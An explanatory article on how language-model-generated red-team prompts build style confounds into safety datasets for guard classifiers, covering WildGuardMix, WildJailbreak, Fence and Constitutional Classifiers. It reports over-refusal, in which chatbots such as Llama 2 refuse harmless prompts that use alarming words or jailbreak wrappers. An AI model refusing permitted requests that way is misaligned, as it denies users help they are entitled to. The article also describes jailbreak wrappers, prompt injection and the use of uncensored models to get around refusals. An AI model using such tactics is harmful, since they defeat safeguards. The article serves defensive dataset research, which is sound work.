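# How synthetic red-team prompt generation builds style confounds into safety datasets

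## What a style confound in a safety dataset is

A safety dataset is a collection of prompts, or requests to a language model, each labeled harmful if a system should block or refuse it and benign if a system should answer it. Developers use these datasets to build and test the filters around chatbots. Language models now write many of the prompts, and the harmful ones are often phrased differently from the benign ones. The dataset then has a style confound, which is a link between how a prompt is written and its label that holds in the dataset but not in the requests the filter will receive in use. A filter that learns this link can score well on the dataset without distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones.

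### What the datasets are for, and why models write them

Much of this data is used to train guard models, which are separate classifiers that label prompts or responses as harmful or benign. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open guard model of the same name, places the guard in front of the main model, so that an application can use its label to allow a request, block it or pass it to a person. A probe is a filter that needs less compute. It is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that the monitored model produces those activations anyway, so the only added computation is running the probe. Developers also fine-tune chatbots on labelled prompts to make them refuse the harmful ones themselves.

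The prompts used to test these systems often come from the same process as the training prompts. If both sets contain the same confound, a system learns the wrong rule and still scores well on the test.

Harmful examples are scarce. *Fence* (2026), which describes a way to train small guard models, names the lack of adversarial examples as a major obstacle and calls human annotation too slow and expensive at the scale required. Public collections only partly fill the gap. A guard inside a particular product has to catch attacks specific to that product, and *GRAID* (2025) points out that some of these do not look harmful outside their setting. Test data can be missing too. For *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025), researchers generated 2,300 test items because no public benchmark matched the categories of Llama Guard, the guard model under study. Developers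 therefore generate examples themselves. The training data of *AprielGuard* (2025) is entirely synthetic, *HaloGuard 1.0* draws on about 1.26 million generated records, and *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) describes the training data for probes as "almost always synthetic".

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) is an early and influential example of generating red-team prompts with a model. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. It had relied heavily on people writing the attacks by hand, but Perez and colleagues used a language model instead. Given a one-line prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone, the model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply from the target chatbot. The researchers then trained the model with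 a reward for offensive replies. The most aggressive version drew them more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

That repetition is tolerable when the goal is to find failures. Perez and colleagues remark that generated tests need not be perfect, as long as a few among thousands succeed. Repetition is much less tolerable in a labelled dataset. If thousands of synthetic red-team prompts (requests that a language model writes to train or test how a system handles harmful use) share the same wording and the same label, the wording itself becomes a clue to the label.

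### Intent, topic, vocabulary and style

Take two invented prompts, the first harmful in a small way and the second benign:

- "Write a friendly message that gets my flatmate to tell me her email password."
- "hey, how do i stop my flatmate guessing my email password?"

The two prompts share a topic and most of the vocabulary that matters ("flatmate", "email", "password"). They differ in intent, since one writer wants to get into somebody else's account and the other wants to protect their own. They also differ in style, which is how a prompt is written (its length, register, syntax, format and opening words) rather than what it asks for. The harmful prompt is a command with a capital letter and a full stop, while the benign one is a lower-case question with a greeting.

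Style and intent can vary independently. "hey, how do i get my flatmate to tell me her email password?" is as harmful as the original command, and "Write a list of ways to stop my flatmate guessing my email password." is harmless. The label should depend only on intent. But a classifier trained on the original pair, and thousands like it, can separate the classes by either style or intent, because both match the labels.

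Vocabulary is harder to classify, and researchers disagree about whether it is a style confound. Dangerous words carry some information about intent, but they also appear in innocent requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of arson, where a person planning a fire and an investigator working out how one started could equally use "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point".

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set the strictest standard in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should give any information about the label, and that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which usually accompanies praise in a film review. A competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse it and would not judge by the word alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply in *On the Limitations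 of Dataset Balancing* that this standard has no natural limit. They argue that pairs of words can mislead just as single words can, so a consistent developer would have to balance pairs too, then longer combinations, and a dataset balanced over every combination would contain nothing to learn.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers a more usable distinction, between a feature's probability of necessity and its probability of sufficiency. The probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change if the feature changes and everything else stays fixed. The probability of sufficiency is how likely the feature is to produce the label when added to an example with a different label. The opening of a prompt scores low on both, because turning a harmful command into a question leaves it harmful and turning a benign question into a command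 leaves it benign. Replacing "email password" with "shoe size" in the first flatmate prompt removes the harm, so the word "password" is close to necessary there. But it is far from sufficient, because most requests that mention passwords are harmless.

A classifier should ignore a feature that is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it should keep using a necessary one together with its context. Joshi and colleagues found that stripping necessary features out of a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. Gardner and colleagues grant that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels, and a guard developer's goal is closer to that than to testing linguistic competence. It therefore seems right to treat style as the confound proper, and dangerous vocabulary as real but partial evidence that misleads a classifier when it appears under only one label.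 *XSTest* (2023), a test set of prompts with alarming words in safe and unsafe uses, offers a probable example. It attributes Llama 2's refusals of harmless prompts to words like "killing" having appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during the Meta model's safety training. Refusing or blocking a benign request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

### The confound as a quantity

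Let S be the style of a prompt drawn at random from the dataset and Y its label. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how uncertain a value is before anyone looks at it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit; a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. H(S) is then the uncertainty about a prompt's style, and H(S|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who already knows the label. The difference between them is the mutual information of style and label:

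I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y)

If harmful and benign prompts have the same mix of styles, knowing a prompt's label does not help predict its style, and the mutual information between label and style is zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so style provides as much information about the label as the label provides about style.

S has to stand for the whole style, not a single feature. Suppose the harmful prompts are all long commands or short questions, the benign ones are all short commands or long questions, and all four kinds are equally common. Neither length nor whether the prompt is a command or a question helps predict the label on its own, but together they determine it completely. Schwartz and Stanovsky make the same argument about pairs of words.

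To be a confound, a style feature must have nonzero mutual information with the label, and that link must fail in deployment. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) shows that individual features in language data almost always correlate with labels, often for legitimate reasons, and that no statistic computed from the dataset can separate the harmless correlations from the harmful ones. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the task.

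Generated prompts usually give good reason to expect that failure. An instruction such as "write a harmful request" both fixes the label and shapes the wording, so it is a confound in the statistical sense, a common cause of both. Real users never received that instruction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls correlations like this "induced". They arise because the dataset's distribution differs from the world's.

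Style and intent sometimes do go together in live traffic. *Baszta* (2026), on a Polish safety classifier, reports that the harmful prompts in its test set are imperatives, while most of the training data is declarative, and treats the imperative as the form a deployed classifier encounters. A developer might therefore want the classifier to count a command as some evidence of harm. But people who send harmful requests can easily rephrase a command as a question, so a rule based on wording will fail as soon as someone tries to get around it, even if the link between wording and intent is real today.

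### A rule that uses only the first word

Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts. An imperative such as "Write" or "Give" begins 900 of the harmful prompts but only 100 of the benign ones. A rule that labels a prompt harmful if its first word is an imperative, and benign otherwise, would classify 900 prompts of each kind correctly. It would be 90% accurate without taking into account what was being requested.

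Half of the prompts open with an imperative, so H(S) is one bit. Within each class the split is 90 to 10, which has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits, so the first word removes roughly half of the uncertainty about the label. Testing on a held-out random fifth of the data would not expose the problem, because the same split holds there and the rule would again score about 90%.

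If 60% of the requests in each class open with an imperative in deployment, the rule catches 600 of 1,000 harmful requests and correctly passes 400 of 1,000 benign ones. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The result is the same for any share p of imperatives, as long as both classes have the same share. The rule is right on p of the harmful requests and 1 − p of the benign ones, which average to a half when the classes are the same size.

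Live traffic is rarely so balanced, so the rule would look worse in practice. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, it would flag 60 harmful requests and 5,940 benign ones.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. A confound in the data makes it possible for a classifier to learn a shortcut but doesn't guarantee that it will, though *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious prompts relied on both phrasing and trigger words.

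The numbers above are invented, but the pattern occurs in real data. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, examined the training data of WildGuard, an open guard model, and found that its safe prompts are typically questions while its harmful ones tend to be commands. They scored every word w against every label y by p(w,y) · log(p(y|w)/p(y)), which is that pair's contribution to the mutual information between words and labels. The five entries most strongly tied to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". They then measured what share of each prompt consists of the words most associated with each label. In WildGuard's training set, the average safe prompt is 33% safe-associated words and 16.5% harmful-associated words. In ToxicChat, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the average safe prompt is 10.7% safe-associated words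 and 23.8% harmful-associated words. The lists mix style with some vocabulary ("controversial" is among the harmful-associated words), so the figures do not isolate style, but they do show a link between wording and label in the training data that does not hold in ToxicChat.

### A precedent from 2018

Researchers met the same problem earlier in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For a large dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read each premise and wrote three hypotheses, one per label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, yet the classifier chose it 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing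 the most common label. It could do this because the workers wrote differently for each label. To contradict a premise, they tended to add words like "not" or "nobody". For a hypothesis that might or might not be true, they tended to add a reason or a purpose, which also made it longer. Some habits probably came from the guidelines, whose worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors"; "animal" and "outdoors" became markers of a hypothesis that follows. The link between negation and contradiction does not hold in text produced under more natural conditions, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021). *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar artifacts when language models write the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues add that the artifacts made no individual example incorrect.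 A reviewer checking examples one at a time would therefore have had little chance of noticing the skew in the distribution.

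## Choosing the sources of harmful and benign prompts

SNLI's crowd workers left traces of the label in their writing because each label gave them a different writing task. A safety dataset can pick up such traces earlier, when a developer chooses a source for each class of prompts. If the harmful and benign prompts come from different sources, any difference in writing habits between those sources becomes a difference between the classes. Developers mostly use one of five arrangements. Each ties different traits to the label, and some are much easier to correct than others.

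### Harmful benchmark prompts with an unrelated benign set

The easiest option is to take harmful prompts from an existing benchmark and benign prompts from a general-purpose collection. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) note in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* that HarmBench, which researchers use to compare ways of attacking chatbots, has no benign prompts. Anyone training a classifier on it has to get them elsewhere. Two convenient choices are Alpaca, about 52,000 instructions that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model, and Dolly, about 15,000 that Databricks employees wrote.

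The harmful prompts from the benchmarks are about malware, fraud and weapons, while the benign prompts are mostly about everyday things, so topic predicts the label. A classifier can then score well by learning which subjects sound dangerous, but in use it will block a fire investigator who asks about accelerants.

The sources can also differ in style. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes a method for generating jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. It reprints six HarmBench prompts as starting points. All six are commands, and four begin with "Write". Six prompts are not much evidence about a benchmark, but pairing prompts like these with a benign set full of questions would make the command form a sign of harm.

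A benchmark with only one class of prompt is also a poor test. Ilin and colleagues' classifiers score a perfect 1.0 on HarmBench for the area under the precision-recall curve, but any classifier would, because HarmBench has no benign prompts that could be misclassified as harmful.

WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard guard model, contains a milder version of this mismatch. Its training set combines direct requests that GPT-4 wrote, jailbreak-style rewrites of them, logged requests from chatbot users, and prompts that human annotators wrote for earlier datasets. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that 6,000 of the annotators' benign prompts came from the helpfulness part of an Anthropic dataset.

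About half of the 48,783 standalone prompts (those without a response attached) are harmful, but the individual sources are unbalanced. GPT-4's direct prompts are 77% harmful (10,451 harmful and 3,086 benign), while the annotators' prompts are 78% benign (7,361 benign and 2,130 harmful). A classifier that could only distinguish GPT-4's writing from a person's could label 77% of the prompts in these two groups correctly by calling GPT-4's harmful and the annotators' benign, whereas labeling every prompt harmful would be correct for 55%.

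The logged requests are the exception, with 944 harmful and 944 benign prompts from the same chat logs. When Rao and colleagues removed these prompts from the training data, WildGuard's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat. That benchmark also consists of real requests, so the drop could reflect the loss of realistic phrasing as much as the loss of a balanced source. The labels are also a weak point because they came from OpenAI's Moderation API, which scored an F1 of only 25.4 out of 100 on ToxicChat in the same paper.

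### One model with separate instructions

Using the same model to write both harmful and benign prompts removes the difference between authors, but not the difference between the instructions it gets for each class. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* introduces WildJailbreak, a training set that shows how much can still differ. It has about 262,000 prompts with responses, in four components. Two components contain direct requests, and the other two put a direct request inside a wrapper, meaning a framing or format such as a role-play scene.

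| Component | Prompts | Who wrote the prompts | Starting material | Filters reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 | 13 risk categories, with five hand-collected examples for each | Removal of prompts with overlapping word sequences; a classifier that removes harmless prompts |
| Direct benign | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Ten categories from XSTest, plus sensitive topics handled harmlessly | None |
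| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B | The direct harmful prompts and two to seven jailbreak tactics | Removal of off-topic and low-risk prompts; thinning of common openings |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B | The direct benign prompts and a selection of jailbreak tactics | Removal of prompts that the classifier considers risky |

GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, refusing the direct harmful prompts and complying with the benign ones. The adversarial harmful prompts are paired with the refusals written for their direct versions.

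The researchers told GPT-4 to write direct harmful requests that would break a use policy. They based the direct benign prompts on XSTest's categories of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as homonyms, figures of speech, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. A typical example is "How can I hack my way through a jungle?"

These categories put words like "hack" into both classes, which weakens the link between dangerous vocabulary and the label. But the two classes also tend to use different kinds of sentence. Among the prompts that *WILDTEAMING at Scale* lists to illustrate its categories, 12 of the 15 benign ones are questions and nine of the 12 harmful ones are commands. The most frequent phrases in the finished components show the same tendency.

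WildGuardMix uses separate instructions too, and Rao and colleagues published them. For harmful prompts, the researchers listed narrow topics by hand, such as body shaming, and gave GPT-4 one topic at a time with a description of its category. They told GPT-4 to write three requests that a model should refuse and to be "as specific as possible and realistic to what a user might request". For benign prompts, they asked for requests that only seem harmful and gave one example, "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" They asked for these to be diverse, but not specific or realistic. The harmful prompts are therefore likely to be more detailed than the benign ones, regardless of how real users write. The benign example is also a question, which may help explain the split between questions and commands that Tasawong and colleagues found in WildGuard's training data.

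The adversarial harmful and benign prompts in WildJailbreak are better matched. The researchers used GPT-4 to extract about 105,000 jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and grouped them into 5,688 clusters. They then applied tactics from the 500 most common clusters to both harmful and benign requests, so a role-play scene can appear under either label.

In an experiment in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 chatbot on general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. When the WildJailbreak data included only the harmful components, the chatbot refused 54.4% of benign test prompts with jailbreak wrappers. With all four components, it refused 1.6%. The benign test prompts came from the same generation method as the training prompts, so the second figure may understate how often the chatbot would refuse other benign prompts with wrappers. Still, the gap is good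 evidence that a model will treat a wrapper as harmful if it has only seen the wrapper on harmful requests.

Responses can also carry a confound. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,651 refusals to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, and every one of those refusals is labeled "unharmful".

### A different model for each class

Safety-trained models often refuse to write harmful prompts. A developer can get around this by generating those prompts with an uncensored model, one whose makers have removed or left out the training to refuse. In July 2025, Ilin and colleagues at Apple used uncensored models to produce 500,000 unsafe queries and censored models to produce 500,000 safe ones. Each set contained 400,000 new queries and 100,000 paraphrases of existing ones.

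Each prompt's author now depends on its label. Models differ in their favourite openings, typical sentence length and formality, so in this dataset each of these habits helps predict whether a prompt is labelled harmful. Some of the instructions would increase the differences in style. One template for unsafe music requests calls for the most "tactless", "distressing, or pessimistic" phrasing and limits the query to a short sentence, but real people who ask for something harmful can be polite and long-winded.

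The researchers trained a small guard model on the original data and then on growing amounts of synthetic data. On ToxicChat, the first 100,000 synthetic samples raised its F1 from 0.49 to 0.59, but with a million samples it fell back to 0.55. On HarmBench, F1 rose fairly steadily, from 0.85 to 0.88. This would be expected if the guard were increasingly learning the generators' stylistic patterns, which don't help on real conversations. The results don't prove this, because HarmBench has no benign prompts, so a guard can raise its score by flagging more, and because the experiment didn't vary which model wrote which class.

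A second result supports this. Ilin and colleagues converted each synthetic query generated from ToxicChat into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text) and discarded those least similar to real validation examples. A guard trained on the rest reached an F1 of 0.77 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.55 for one trained on all one million queries. Much of the synthetic data was evidently too unlike real requests to be useful, though the filter could have removed strange topics as well as strange phrasing.

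An uncensored model can easily write benign prompts as well as harmful ones, so the simple remedy is to use it for both classes and leave out the censored model.

### Real prompts for one class and synthetic prompts for the other

A company with a working chatbot has plenty of harmless queries in its logs but few attacks, so it is natural to use the logs for the benign class and generate the harmful one. For example, in *Fence*, published in July 2026, researchers at JPMorgan Chase trained a guard against prompt injection (attempts to override a chatbot's instructions) using 500 harmless queries from the logs of a financial search engine and 500 unsafe ones they generated. For a guard against off-topic questions to a banking chatbot, they used 250 of each.

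In these datasets, any sign of machine writing indicates that a prompt is harmful. A guard that learned this would be dangerous, because it would treat human-sounding prompts as safe, and most attackers type their own. The reverse arrangement, with real attacks and synthetic benign prompts, would push the guard towards blocking ordinary users.

The Fence method addresses this problem with three language models. The generator writes unsafe queries, either from scratch with real queries as examples or by altering a real query. The discriminator receives one real and one synthetic query and must identify which is which and give reasons. The optimizer uses those reasons to rewrite the generator's prompt so that the next batch has fewer of the features that distinguished synthetic queries from real ones. The cycle repeats until the optimizer predicts little further improvement or the cycle reaches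 a fixed limit.

The confound interfered with the method. Because every synthetic query was unsafe and every real one was harmless, the discriminator could tell them apart by harm alone, without considering how they were written. The researchers had to revise its prompt several times to prevent this. When they let the optimizer rewrite the discriminator's prompt as well, the first revision already described real data as safe and synthetic data as harmful. They went back to a fixed prompt with instructions to consider only language patterns, coherence and similar features. The same confound could lead the guard to make the reverse inference and classify queries as harmful because they seem synthetic.

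All the test queries were real and labelled by people, which makes the results more informative than most. On prompt injection, a small Gemma model trained on data from the full cycle reached a macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 0.92, compared with 0.86 when the generator made only one pass. On off-topic questions, the scores were 0.66 and 0.45.

The first result is encouraging, because a guard that relied heavily on signs of machine writing could not have done so well on real attacks. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the off-topic test had 154 safe and 46 unsafe queries, so a guard that passed every query would be 77% accurate, with a macro F1 of about 0.44. The single-pass guard was hardly better than that, and the full-cycle guard was 76% accurate. The comparison also can't show whether the cycle helped by hiding signs of machine writing or by producing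 better attacks.

A developer without time for such a cycle has two simpler options. One is to have the generator write benign queries too. Synthetic queries could then be harmful or benign, but real ones would still always be benign. The other is to have the generator paraphrase the logged queries and to train on the paraphrases alone. This removes the link between source and label in both directions, but it also removes the only authentic phrasing in the dataset.

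### One written policy for both classes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used a more unified method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", which consists of two plain-language lists: the kinds of content a classifier should block and the kinds it should allow. A helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse, generated queries for every category on both lists. It then wrote harmful and harmless responses, and another model filtered out accidental refusals.

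The researchers then varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the system prompts around them, applying jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes. They describe augmenting both harmful and harmless examples for the prototype that outside testers attacked, so a translation or an odd format would not by itself indicate harm. They also added harmless queries from contractors.

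The harmless list for a classifier meant to catch only requests about chemical weapons covers harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, such as phishing and counterfeiting. Including harmful topics on the harmless list stops the classifier from treating a generally criminal tone as evidence of a chemical weapon. Harmless chemistry stops it from treating chemical terms alone as evidence. When Sharma and colleagues left out any one of the three areas, performance fell, especially for the classifier that checks responses.

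They also removed all the generated harmless data and kept only a fixed pool of benign examples, which is close to using an unrelated benign set alongside the harmful prompts. Including the generated data improved robustness by over 40%, measured by how many jailbreaks the classifiers caught. This is the best evidence here that an unrelated benign set is not enough. But the generated data differed from the pool in topic and author, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from matching style.

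Even one policy leaves some traits correlated with the label. Nearly every entry under harmless chemistry begins with a verb like "explaining", "describing" or "discussing", while the harmful entries are about acquiring, producing and delivering chemicals. Prompts generated from these lists will probably differ in the same way. Part of that difference is legitimate, since an explanation of how soap works is less dangerous than a production method. But people also ask harmless questions about how to make things, and a harmful request can begin with "explain". The contractors' queries add another correlation, because they supply human writing only for the benign class.

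Sharma and colleagues also had trouble with hard negatives, which are benign prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. They used a model to generate new attacks and benign counterparts. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, they discarded this data because the "benign" examples were so close to the forbidden categories that the labels were unreliable. The decision is defensible, since a mislabelled hard negative teaches the classifier to treat a harmful prompt as benign, but it also removes the examples that would best train a classifier to judge intent.

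The finished classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, and larger classifiers did make fewer of these mistakes. A shortage of hard negatives could also have contributed.

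In the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the classifiers but trained them on synthetic data made in the same way. The new classifiers evaluate each response together with its prompt, and a first stage that uses little compute passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more. The final version used a probe as the first stage and refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Cunningham and colleagues leave it to future work to make the data more like real traffic and to generate examples targeted at the boundary between harmful and harmless.

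### Filters that treat the classes differently

Generators produce duplicates, refusals and mislabelled prompts, so every dataset needs some cleaning. If the cleaning differs between harmful and benign prompts, it can introduce a new confound.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, and 200 in each class begin with "Can you provide". At this point, the opening doesn't help predict the label. The developer then removes near-duplicates from the harmful class only, which deletes 150 of the 200 harmful prompts with that opening. This leaves 250 prompts with that opening, 200 of them benign, so guessing that such a prompt is benign would now be right 80% of the time.

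WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix both have this asymmetry, at least as their papers describe them. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports removing overlapping prompts from the direct harmful component but not the benign one, and thinning out openings such as "Imagine" and "You are a" only in the adversarial harmful component. Rao and colleagues describe removing duplicates, based on shared three-word sequences, when generating direct harmful prompts, but mention no such step for the benign ones.

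Filters that check for harm can add a subtler style confound. For WildJailbreak, researchers trained a classifier on about 16,000 prompts that GPT-4 had labeled the same way under four different instructions. They used it to remove harmful prompts that seemed too mild and adversarial benign prompts that seemed too risky. This corrects many wrong labels, but it also widens the difference between the two classes on whatever features the classifier uses. If the classifier partly relies on blunt wording as a sign of harm, it will discard politely worded harmful prompts and bluntly worded benign ones, leaving a dataset in which blunt wording helps predict the harmful label.

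Ilin and colleagues' filter also treats the two classes unequally. Several language models vote on whether each query is safe, and the filter removes a query from either class if they confidently vote against its label. A second rule removes any query labelled unsafe that the models do not classify as unsafe, even when their vote is uncertain. Benign queries have no equivalent rule, so the unsafe class loses more of its ambiguous queries and ends up more blatant than the attacks a guard model will encounter.

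A test set can also draw its harmful and benign prompts from different sources. For WildJailbreak's adversarial test, the researchers built the harmful prompts from HarmBench requests, replaced common openings with synonyms ("Picture yourself as" for "Imagine you are"), and kept only prompts that had jailbroken at least one chatbot. They built the benign prompts with the method they had used for training data and kept those that at least three people judged harmless. Each choice is reasonable, but the harmful and benign prompts differ in origin, editing and selection as well as in intent.

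Running every filter on both classes takes very little extra work. If a filter makes sense for only one class, a developer can at least compare the lengths and openings of the prompts before and after filtering to see what else it removed.

Most of the fixes below are based on how each confound arises and haven't been tested in controlled experiments. The first has the most support, from Sharma and colleagues' experiment with generated harmless data.

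| Arrangement | Traits tied to the label | Cheapest fix |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful benchmark with an unrelated benign set | Topic, vocabulary, and the writing habits of each source | Generate benign prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, and keep the unrelated set as a supplement |
| One model with separate instructions (WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix) | Anything that only one instruction requests or illustrates, such as detail or question form | Use one instruction for both classes and change only the description of intent |
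| A different model for each class (Ilin and colleagues) | Each model's phrasing, tone and typical length | Have the uncensored model write both classes |
| Real benign prompts with synthetic harmful ones (*Fence*) | Signs of machine writing | Have the generator paraphrase the real prompts, and train on the paraphrases |
| One policy for both classes (*Constitutional Classifiers*) | The kind of task, such as explaining or producing; human writing in the added benign pool | Use the same range of verbs in both lists, and paraphrase the benign pool with the same model |
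| Any of these, with filters on one class only | Repetition, common openings and bluntness | Run every filter on both classes |

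## Writing the instructions and examples given to the generator

Even when one model writes both the harmful and the benign prompts, the developer has to tell it what to write, usually with a short description and a few examples. These can leave a template in the data, meaning a wording or sentence pattern that recurs across many prompts. If the two classes have separate instructions, they tend to end up with different templates.

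If a developer asks for harmful prompts and gives three examples, two of which begin with "Write a", many of the new prompts will begin the same way, because the generator tends to continue the pattern it is given. Where the examples leave the wording open, the generator uses the phrasings that its training made most probable, and those change little between batches. The developer then sends the same instruction thousands of times to get enough data. A person writing that many prompts would eventually notice the repetition, but the generator usually starts each batch with no record of the earlier ones, so it can repeat the same opening indefinitely.

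### Copying the form of the examples

Much of today's practice goes back to *Self-Instruct* (2022), which started with 175 tasks written by people and used GPT-3 to turn them into 52,445 new instructions. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) gave the same 175 tasks as examples to a newer OpenAI model. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a method for generating instructions, still uses Alpaca's instruction to the generator.

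*Self-Instruct* checked the variety of its generated instructions by extracting the main verb and its object from each one. Instructions that paired one of the 20 most common verbs with one of that verb's four most common objects made up only 14% of the set. It also compared each new instruction with the most similar of the 175 originals using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Many had little overlap with any original. *SeRL* (2025) applied similar checks to generated maths problems and concluded that the model was not merely mimicking its examples.

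Neither check would catch prompts that share a template. "How can I remove red wine from carpet?" and "How can I teach my daughter long division?" share only three of their eight words, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.375. Their verbs and objects also differ, so both checks would count them as varied, although they have the same opening and nearly the same structure.

The clearest evidence that examples shape the form of new data comes from human writers. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks and the instructions given to the crowd workers who wrote them. The instructions contained about eight examples on average. For each benchmark, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the examples, such as questions beginning "How long did". On average, 73% of the examples followed that pattern, as did about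 61% of the questions the workers then wrote.

Those figures could simply mean that some tasks call for particular kinds of question. To test this, Parmar and colleagues had ten participants write questions for two of the benchmarks, with and without examples in the instructions. For questions about how long events last, participants used "how long" in 68% of their questions if they had seen examples and in 38% if they hadn't. For the other benchmark, the share beginning "What is the name" was 32% with examples and 8% without. The experiment was small, but the differences are large. Although "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration, participants who hadn't seen examples worded most of their questions differently.

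Giving workers more examples did not reliably help. In five of the 14 benchmarks, all with relatively many examples, the dominant pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. Ten examples with the same opening probably just make the pattern easier to see.

The copied patterns also affected the models trained on the data. Parmar and colleagues trained models for seven of the benchmarks using only questions that followed the dominant pattern. The smaller models averaged an F1 score of 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap, with average scores of 56.4 and 52.4.

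These percentages come from human writers, so they don't transfer directly to language models. But there is at least as much reason to expect copying from a model, because it is trained largely to predict how a text will continue.

### The phrasings a model falls back on

Removing the examples would not remove the templates, since a model also produces repeated patterns that don't come from the examples. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) measure repeated grammatical patterns, even when the words differ. They label every word in a collection of texts with its part of speech, and define a syntactic template as a sequence of labels that recurs at least a set number of times. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have only one word in common, but both follow the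 sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

The researchers had several models summarize film reviews and searched the summaries for templates six words long. On average, 95% of the models' summaries contained at least one, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, which explains some of this gap, but most of the models also used more templates per word than the human summarizers. The gap was much smaller for reviews of medical evidence (88% against 83%), which people also write formulaically.

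Shaib and colleagues traced many of these patterns to the earliest stage of training. For OLMo, an open model with public training data, 75% of its templates were among the most common sequences in a large sample of that data, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. The model had already learned them by the first saved checkpoint, and later fine-tuning did not overwrite them. Changing the sampling settings, which control how often a model picks less probable words, had little effect, and about 97% of OLMo's film summaries contained a template across all the settings tested.

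These texts were much longer than a typical synthetic red-team prompt, so the rates for prompts would be different. The method still shows why telling a generator to avoid certain phrases may not achieve much. "Write a convincing email" and "Draft a persuasive letter" share no content words but follow the same template.

Chat formatting narrows the output further. Chatbots receive each request in a fixed format, with special markers showing where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared the output of five chat models with and without this formatting on nine tasks, including answering questions, finishing stories and recommending books. The instruction alone produced more varied output in most comparisons. When Llama 3 completed short stories from one collection, the average difference in meaning between its versions of the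 same story was 0.19 with the chat format and 0.38 without it. A request for a random news item, repeated 1,024 times in the chat format, produced mostly science news.

Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the variety. Yun and colleagues also found that the format reduced the range of probable next words early in a response. This matters for prompt generation because many of the most obvious templates occur in the opening words.

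Two common ways to increase variety were not enough. Raising the temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, increased variety less with the chat format than without it. Asking the model to be creative made its output as varied as it was without the format on a few tasks but not on most, and it made book recommendations less varied. Dropping the format lowered the quality of the model's answers and made it follow detailed instructions less reliably, so this may not suit a developer who wants prompts that meet a specification.

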